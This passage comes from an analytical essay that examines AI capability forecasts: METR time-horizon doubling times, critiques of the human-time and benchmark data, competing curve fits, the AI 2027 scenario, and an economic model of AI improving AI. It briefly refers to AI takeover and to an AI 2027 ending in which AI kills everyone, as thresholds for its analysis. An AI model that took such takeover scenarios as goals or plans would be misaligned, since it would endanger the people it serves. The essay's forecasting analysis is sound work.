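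Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. Under the formula, it has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%, is 1.39/β halvings below the 50% horizon. Here that is 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in four hours, or that it can work for four hours without failing.

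The choice of success rate matters more for some dangers than for others. A ten-step plan that allows no second attempts would succeed 11% of the time if each step had an 80% chance of success, and 0.1% of the time if each had a 50% chance. An attacker who can try a thousand targets and needs to succeed against only one can do so with a much lower success rate.

The 80% horizon also provides less independent information than it seems to. METR (2026) notes that a two-parameter curve cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time, the curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall. METR called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and would prefer a more flexible curve.

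In the last stage, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* agrees that this is broadly right, but finds that four reasonable curves fit the points equally well and diverge after the data ends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR skips some releases because staff time is limited, so the line does not include every leading model.

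A doubling time calculated from two models can be much less uncertain than the newer model's horizon. Lee gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower figure gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, and the upper figure, though 12 times as large, gives 3.5 months.

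### The successive doubling times

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026 it published Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time now depended on where the trend line began.

| Trend line published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | From 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
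| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The full-period trend had not changed. METR found a doubling time of 196 days both with the old tasks and with a hybrid of old and new estimates, and gives this figure as seven months. But the points were now slightly further from a straight line, as they would be if progress had sped up. Over two years, a doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 13, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by almost 300. A forecast that quotes one of these figures without its starting year omits the choice that matters most. Trends with later starting years better reflect a recent change of pace, but they are based on fewer models, so one unusual result can change the slope.

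METR's larger suite better measures performance on difficult tasks. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. But METR (2026) reported in February that the new suite was already nearly saturated, because the best models solved so much of it that METR could hardly use it to distinguish between them. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, because only the failures set an upper limit. Cotra adds that the suite has few long tasks and that their human times are more often guessed than measured.

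Saturation also gives the statistical method more influence over the result. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But because the correction lowered the newest points most, it also made the trend line less steep.

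### The update of November 2026

METR's next results, published on 20 November, cover abilities that matter in AI research and development (R&D). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The suite now includes tasks that would take people far longer than any of the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks extend the range of the measure, but few people can spend weeks on a test task, so METR has to rely more on estimated times at the top of the scale, where the newest models score.

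The open-ended tasks test judgment in work where feedback is slow or unclear. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the best recent models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

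Two grades a year apart can show an improvement but not a doubling time, because the distance between grades has no unit. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. Newsroom America gives a likely reason why progress is uneven. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to take, because nobody knows for months whether the choice was right.

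This matters for the forecast because AI research involves both kinds of work. If judgment improves as fast as coding but started later, the coding trend gives roughly the right pace, with a delay. If judgment improves slowly, people will still be needed for it long after models can write all the code. METR's evidence is too limited to show which case is right, but it does rule out using the 3.6-month figure as the pace of AI research skill in general.

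### Errors in the human times

Nine days after METR's update, ErnestScribbler posted an independent re-analysis on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters publish. METR's results depend on how long each task takes humans, but its calculation ignores failed human attempts, the uncertainty in an average of only a few people, and the guesswork in the times for tasks that nobody finished. ErnestScribbler calculated how these uncertainties affect the horizons and the doubling time.

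The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The two results fit together because the trend line is straight on a logarithmic axis. If every recorded human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor, and the line shifts without changing its slope. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings. On a trend that doubles every four months, it moves the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months, which is a modest correction to a forecast of catastrophe within three years.

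An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks. They would finish those tasks sooner than the people who set the times for the easy tasks would have, so METR would underestimate the length of the longest tasks. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this, but he has asked METR for the data.

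His blog post was not peer-reviewed. He has published the code, and he says that AI wrote practically all of it. The post shows that the doubling time changes little even when the human times contain a good deal of error, but it does not test whether METR's tasks resemble anything people do at work.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or endanger anyone.

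Witkin's complaint about the sample is weaker now, because ErnestScribbler's results suggest that errors in human times mostly affect the level of the trend. His complaint about realism is stronger. In an attack on a defended network, for example, an opponent reacts, and one mistake can expose the attacker. Even so, his conclusion goes too far. A benchmark of tidy tasks can still show that models improve quickly at them, and some of these tasks, such as finding flaws in software, have dangerous uses. Data from real work would show how much of the improvement carries over to such work, and AI companies have recently begun to publish some.

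OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with agents completing 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

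The meaning of "success" needs checking too. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, included tasks that agents completed with help from people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes such help measures how useful an agent is to a researcher, but it overstates what the agent could do alone, which is what matters for a takeover.

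### Naam's comparison

Naam used company data of this kind to argue that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. By his reading, models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were roughly nine and six hours, respectively, or 33 and 41 times as high. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

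The time horizons on the benchmark side of this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR measurements. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at about five points per doubling, which assumes that the relationship holds for models beyond those used to establish it. If it doesn't hold at the highest scores, part of the gap comes from the conversion.

Another part of the gap may arise because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the task. Naam concedes that an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of the time. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. With the full tenfold correction, the gaps shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3.3 and 4.1. On a trend that doubles every four months, the uncorrected gaps amount to 20 or 21 months of progress, and the corrected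 ones to seven or eight. Tenfold is the upper end of the estimate, so the true gaps probably lie between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

Defenders of the trend can also point out that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months. This fast growth and Naam's slow growth can both be real, because they concern different parts of the success curve. A rough check is to fit METR's formula separately to OpenAI's two rates for March and its two rates for October, placing the tasks at the middle of their ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about 130, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and made the 50% horizon grow much faster than the 80% horizon.

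Two rates per month are very little data, and the 80% figures are far outside the range of the tasks they are based on. OpenAI's researchers may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the calculation is a reason to watch whether agents remain unreliable on short tasks. If they do, AI will keep needing human supervision in work where mistakes have serious consequences, even as it manages longer and longer tasks some of the time.

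Naam makes a good case against reading a benchmark horizon of nine hours as nine hours of real research. His claim that the gap between benchmark and real-world ability keeps widening has weaker support, because it rests on four months of data from one company, and Google has published figures for only one period. If the gap is constant, real-world ability follows the benchmark with a fixed delay of perhaps one or two years. If the gap widens, real-world ability doubles more slowly, and each doubling still needed to reach a dangerous level makes the forecast date later.

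### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues treat growth in task length as growth in capability. They start with METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. From this they conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4". The arithmetic is correct, because 5,000-fold growth takes 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years. But the 5,000-fold growth is in task length, and capability has no comparable unit.

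The forecast is easier to judge in the original unit, because nobody could test whether a system is 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work. If the trend holds, models in 2030 would have about an even chance of completing a well-defined software task that takes a skilled person two months. That would be a remarkable achievement, and it might be dangerous. Later tests can confirm or refute this forecast.

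Other scales give very different numbers for the same progress. At five ECI points per doubling, 12.3 doublings come to about 61 points. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a framework that scores models on ten kinds of cognitive ability. GPT-5 scores 57% on it, about twice GPT-4's 27%. But the trend they extrapolate would make GPT-5 25 times as capable as GPT-4, and AI in 2030 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but that caveat doesn't address the problem of units.

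### A checklist for judging a measure

1. Write down the unit. If a forecaster says that "capability" doubled, find out what they counted and restate the forecast in that unit.
2. Establish whether the quantity is an input, an efficiency gain or an output. An input trend needs separate evidence of what each doubling buys.
3. Find the success rate, and compare it with the reliability that the feared action would require. Check whether people helped.
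4. Look up the first and last dates of the trend line. If moving the start by a year changes the doubling time a lot, use the whole range.
5. See how many tasks the newest models still fail. When they fail hardly any, their scores are closer to lower bounds than to measurements.
6. Separate errors of level from errors of slope. To turn an error of level into a delay, count the doublings it amounts to and multiply by the doubling time.
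7. Compare the benchmark with results from real work at the same success rate and, as far as possible, on the same clock.
8. Ask at what value the quantity would become dangerous, and why there. If the forecaster cannot name one, the trend gives no date for a catastrophe.

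## Choosing a curve and extrapolating it

After choosing a measure, a forecaster has to choose a curve. The forecast date depends heavily on this choice, and past data are seldom enough to determine which curve is right.

### One series, three futures

Suppose someone measured a time horizon once a year and got 1.05, 1.9, 3.9, 7.7 and 16 hours. The table compares these invented measurements with an exponential that doubles every year, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, and a faster-than-exponential curve whose first doubling takes 1.2 years and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before.

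| Year | Measurement (hours) | Exponential | S-curve | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 44 | 107 |
| 8 | – | 256 | 77 | 1,540 |
| 10 | – | 1,024 | 94 | 147,000 |

Every curve comes within 10% of every measurement, and actual measurements of time horizons are far less precise than that. Yet by year 8 the highest curve is 20 times the lowest, and in year 12 the highest curve reaches infinity.

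The ceiling of 100 hours is also arbitrary. S-curves with ceilings of 50 hours and a million hours both stay within 10% of all five measurements. Until growth visibly slows, the data hardly constrain the ceiling.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal ran into the same problem with METR's real data in June 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The post then drew six curves through the data, including an S-curve, and gave a plausible rationale for each, though titotal endorsed none of them. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman AI programmers ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

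### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most detailed case that METR's trend may be about to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of its own S-curve was far in the future. In the new fit, the inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

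The difference probably comes from how the two teams measure errors. METR measures them in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value counts as the same error at four seconds and at four hours. Ge and colleagues square errors in the horizon itself, so the two-hour error counts about 13 million times as much as the two-second one. The newest few models therefore determine the shape of their curve, and GPT-2 hardly affects it. From September 2024 to November 2025, the horizon's growth in hours looked roughly linear, as it does in the middle of an S-curve.

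Logarithms suit a quantity that grows by large factors, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses them for the same data. Plain hours are also reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the newest models. But if switching between the two can move the inflection point from the distant future into the past, its date is weak evidence about AI.

The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 by the paper's measure, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair, because each curve minimises a different kind of error. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and Ge and colleagues test every curve on the same points used to fit it.

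### Base ability and reasoning ability

Since a fit alone cannot rule out either shape, Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a plateau. They split a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes mainly from the size of the model and its training data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step, as OpenAI began to do with its o1 models in 2024. The time horizon h depends on both:

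h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the two parts are multiplied, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the horizon growing while base ability levels off. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

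The paper proves a result for a simplified version in which ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every factor grows exponentially, and the product's growth rate is the sum of theirs. That rate falls each time a factor passes its inflection point, and after the last one the product levels off. With two factors that initially grow at the same rate, the product's growth rate would fall to half its starting value, then to zero.

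This conclusion depends on the list of techniques being complete. A third technique would postpone the plateau, and the paper leaves it to others to judge whether to expect a third. Kurzweil's succession of S-curves also depends on new curves arriving, but he assumes that the next one always will.

The paper's comparison of growth curves is also poor evidence that growth is S-shaped. Its two-part S-curve has an error of 204, while a version in which both parts grow exponentially has an error of 2,875, over eight times that of METR's simple exponential. But the exponential version becomes METR's curve when the reasoning term is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. It does worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on time horizons.

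Their stated aim is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They do show that the existing forecasts are fragile, but in the abstract they also say that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term, which their fits cannot establish.

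### "Exponential blindness" and the later models

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, cites the paper as an amusing case of "exponential blindness", the habit of underestimating fast growth. According to the post, the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the paper appeared showed that the trend was "alive and well" and effectively debunked the paper.

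The diagnosis is unfair because people in the experiments on exponential growth misjudged a series by intuition, while Ge and colleagues fitted several curves and explained why they preferred one. Whether that choice was right depends on how later models scored.

Their simple S-curve can be tested because its inflection point lies at half its ceiling. The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection point, gives a rough limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at about 3.6 hours. If the curve was no higher than that at the inflection point, its ceiling is at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that in February 2026, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

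That one result does not quite refute the curve, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. But in November METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. A quantity close to its ceiling does not double that quickly, so the simple S-curve, as fitted, is almost certainly wrong.

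The two-part model's forecast matched METR's trend until July 2026, so models released in February could not refute it. By November the forecast implied a marked slowdown, but METR's update showed no sign of one. METR had added tasks to its suite by then, so the comparison is not exact, but the evidence so far is against an early plateau.

After such a failure, forecasters can refit an S-curve to include the new points above the old curve. This gives it a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and the fit looks good again. Defenders of the two-part model can also say that a breakthrough occurred. To make the hypothesis testable, they would have to state in advance what counts as a breakthrough and by what date growth should slow without one.

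### AI 2027 and doublings that shrink

The best-known forecast with a faster-than-exponential curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then automates the economy. Depending on what governments do, AI kills everyone in one ending and people survive in another. Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

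AI 2027 uses 2027 as a plausible year, not as its authors' central estimate. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median date, which he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was 2030. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend for the 80% time horizon. It starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They gave a probability of about 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, about 45% to a constant doubling time, and the remaining 10% to each doubling taking longer than the last.

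If T₀ is the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shrinks, infinitely many doublings take

T₀ · (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = T₀/α

With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the total is 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does.

The main reason given for this shape is that an AI which outperforms people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually grow faster than exponentially. METR's original report made the same argument.

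They also argue that long tasks depend on the general skills of planning, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Someone who can manage a project for a year can probably manage one for two years. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on separate pieces of knowledge, which carry over less well to other tasks. If AI develops the same way, later doublings should be easier.

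Neither argument shows that the doubling time shrinks by 10%, or that it is shrinking now. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), Lifland describes estimating how much harder various jumps in task length are, without checking what his answers implied for the model. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. He expects the effect to become substantial once horizons reach weeks or months, and he calls these estimates weak evidence.

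### How much of the early date depends on the shape

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the 2025 model, with its authors' median settings, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling takes less time than the last, and in September 2028 if doubling times do not shrink. Those dates are 21 and 41 months after the model's publication, so choosing the first curve roughly halves the wait. Even the second case includes some acceleration, because the model assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

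The choice had a similar effect on the project's next model, published in December 2025. In it, Kokotajlo forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Assuming constant doubling times instead of ones that shrink made his date five years later, 2034. But when he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the date was 2030, so a forecaster who trusts the recent pace depends much less on shrinking doubling times to get an early date.

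Errors in the code mattered as much as the choice of curve. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler 2025 model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### titotal's objections and the reply

titotal's most striking objection follows from the formula T₀/α, which does not contain the starting horizon. A model that today could manage only tasks of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The forecast then depends almost entirely on two numbers, the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shrink, and the original model treated the second as known exactly.

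The AI Futures Project replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. The group thinks doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the date. If a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months to double, a 7.5-minute horizon would have taken 5 months. Under this rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds postpones the date when the horizon becomes infinite by about 160 years. This removes the absurd result, but the reply gives no evidence for how fast doubling times shrink.

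titotal also disputed the argument from infinite horizons. METR grades an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person. As long as success keeps falling on longer tasks, the 80% horizon remains finite, however good the AI is. Lifland's answer is that an AI with much better long-term planning than people would probably stay above 80% at any length, since the model allows it as much time as a person would take. He grants that success might still fall below 80% on extremely long tasks. In that case the horizon would be very large but finite, and the argument for shrinking doublings would be weaker.

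Against the claim that long tasks are easier to learn, titotal pointed out that current AI depends on large amounts of training data, and there are many more worked examples of one-week projects than of one-year projects. The curve also grows strangely fast late on. With the original settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is hardly enough time to build new data centres or collect much new data. Defenders of the curve therefore have to claim that tasks of these two lengths require almost the same skills.

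To test the model against the past, titotal also extended it backwards and found that the curve with shrinking doubling times missed METR's earlier points. The forecasters traced much of the problem to a bug. The corrected curve fits the past far better, though they admit this was luck because they had not checked the fit. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another commentator thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match. A poor match is still a good reason to doubt a curve, even though a close one does little to confirm it.

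titotal found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Two of the forecasters had plotted new AI models on this graph and treated the match as weak support for their forecast. Lifland later agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. When new results match a predicted line, it helps to check that the line came from the forecaster's model.

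The authors still favour a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and now think they should have given it more than 45% probability. But in August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement over the curve's shape "can lead to vastly different predictions", and it added two methods that depend less on the shape. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

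All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for all three and say they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The results do show that an early date no longer depends on using the most disputed curve.

### From 16 hours to a working year

With a constant doubling time, anyone can do the extrapolation by hand. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, which is slightly above the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching a target horizon takes

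months = doubling time · log₂(target/start)

A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times the starting value, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the starting value, or 7.0 doublings.

Naam's comparison with OpenAI's own tasks suggests a much lower starting point. His uncorrected gap was a factor of 33, which reduces 16 hours to 29 minutes, so every target takes 5.0 more doublings to reach. The table combines both starting points with METR's fastest and slowest published paces, and adds a version in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

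| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 11 | 19 |
| 16 hours | 3.6 months | 12 | 25 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 24 | 49 |
| 29 minutes | 3.6 months | 30 | 43 |
| 29 minutes | 7 months | 59 | 84 |

A lower start causes a fixed delay, because five extra doublings at 3.6 months each take 18 months whether the target is a working month or a working year. A slower pace makes every doubling take longer, so its delay grows with the number of doublings needed to reach the target. It adds 12 months for a working month and 24 for a working year. The two delays are equal at a target of about four working months, and the slower pace adds more for longer targets. With both changes, the forecast reaches a working year in about seven years instead of two.

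Forecasters also disagree widely about what horizon would suffice to automate coding. For the original *AI 2027* model, one forecaster set the threshold at 1.5 working months and Lifland set it at ten years, which is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach Lifland's threshold 23 months after the shorter one. That is almost as long as it would take to grow from 16 hours to a working year.

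### What could justify a curve

Because so many curves fit the data points, a forecaster needs other evidence to choose one. A known ceiling, such as 100% for test accuracy, would justify an S-curve. Time horizons have no known ceiling, and guessing one can determine the forecast before the curve is fitted.

*AI 2027*, for example, based a second model on an S-curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. It assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and forecast when AI would reach 1.5, its estimate of the best human performance. Changing the ceiling to 1.75 or 2.25 made little difference to the forecast, and *AI 2027* took this as a sign of robustness. titotal pointed out that all three ceilings are above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve implied that AI had almost reached it already,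 which titotal didn't believe either.

A known mechanism is better evidence, because it also indicates what would change the trend. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explores a possible mechanism by treating a long task as a sequence of steps. In the simplest model of this kind, each step fails with a small probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.5% gives 138. The horizon grows exponentially if developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals.

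Researchers could check this by measuring errors per step. If some errors remain however much a model is trained, the horizon levels off. If models learn to detect and correct their mistakes, a single mistake no longer ruins a task, and the horizon could grow faster than the error rate falls. This simple model can therefore produce all three shapes, depending on whether some errors persist and how well models correct them, which researchers can study separately from the trend line.

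The third kind of evidence concerns inputs, such as computing power and investment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name trends in these two among the few genuinely predictive signals for AI forecasts. An output trend that depends on exponential growth in inputs will bend if that growth speeds up or slows down, even if nothing about AI itself has changed.

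Money is the easiest limit to check. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If computing gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, a factor of 1.4 a year, spending on the largest training runs has to grow 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to more than $300 billion in five years. Revenue might cover this for some time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, roughly the size of the world economy. A lack of money therefore need not stop the trend within three years, but spending cannot keep growing at this rate far into the 2030s.

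Power and chips could become scarce sooner, because power plants and chip factories take years to build. These long lead times also help with forecasting, because orders and construction sites show years ahead how much capacity can exist. Suppose a shortage made training compute take twice as long to double. If growth in compute drives the whole horizon trend, the horizon's doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2, and it reaches a working year in 50 months instead of 25. If half the trend comes from better methods and the shortage doesn't slow them, the doubling time rises only to 4.8 months, and the horizon reaches a working year in 33 months. The effect of a shortage therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from compute, and better methods may themselves require compute for experiments.

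In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, back towards the long-run trend. His argument was about inputs. He noted that the acceleration since 2024 coincided with a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. A method that uses 5% of a company's training compute can grow 20-fold by taking a larger share, but after that it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown yet, but the period he gave runs until the end of 2027.

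## Working out whether AI that improves AI would speed progress up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how large each improvement would be. Economists have a model of how research effort improves technology. Applied to AI, it gives a condition under which progress would speed up, and researchers can use data to test, at least roughly, whether that condition holds.

### The condition for acceleration

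Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, developers get the same result from half the computing power. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, software grows each year by a percentage that depends on both:

growth rate of S = a · R^λ / S^β

where a is a constant. In words: more effort speeds growth up, and the progress already made slows it down, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The number β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The number λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the staff less than doubles the pace.

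While people do the research, effort grows only if companies hire. If the staff stays constant, growth slows as S rises. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, so each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the feedback strength r. Economists estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software by that of effort over a period when both were fairly steady. If effort doubles every ten months and software every eight, r is 1.25.

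Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to S. Replacing R with S in the formula gives

growth rate of S = constant · S^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as software improves. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

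| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13% less time than the last | 3.4 months | 70 months | 87 months | 93 months |
| 1 | The same time as the last | 12 months | 120 months | 240 months | Never |
| 0.83 | 15% more time than the last | 42 months | 242 months | 1,211 months | Never |

If r is 1.25, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into about 7.7 times the first doubling time. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so only finitely many happen before any given date. Duplicated work weakens both the speed-up and the slowdown. For example, if λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.25, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and infinitely many take 15 times the first doubling time.

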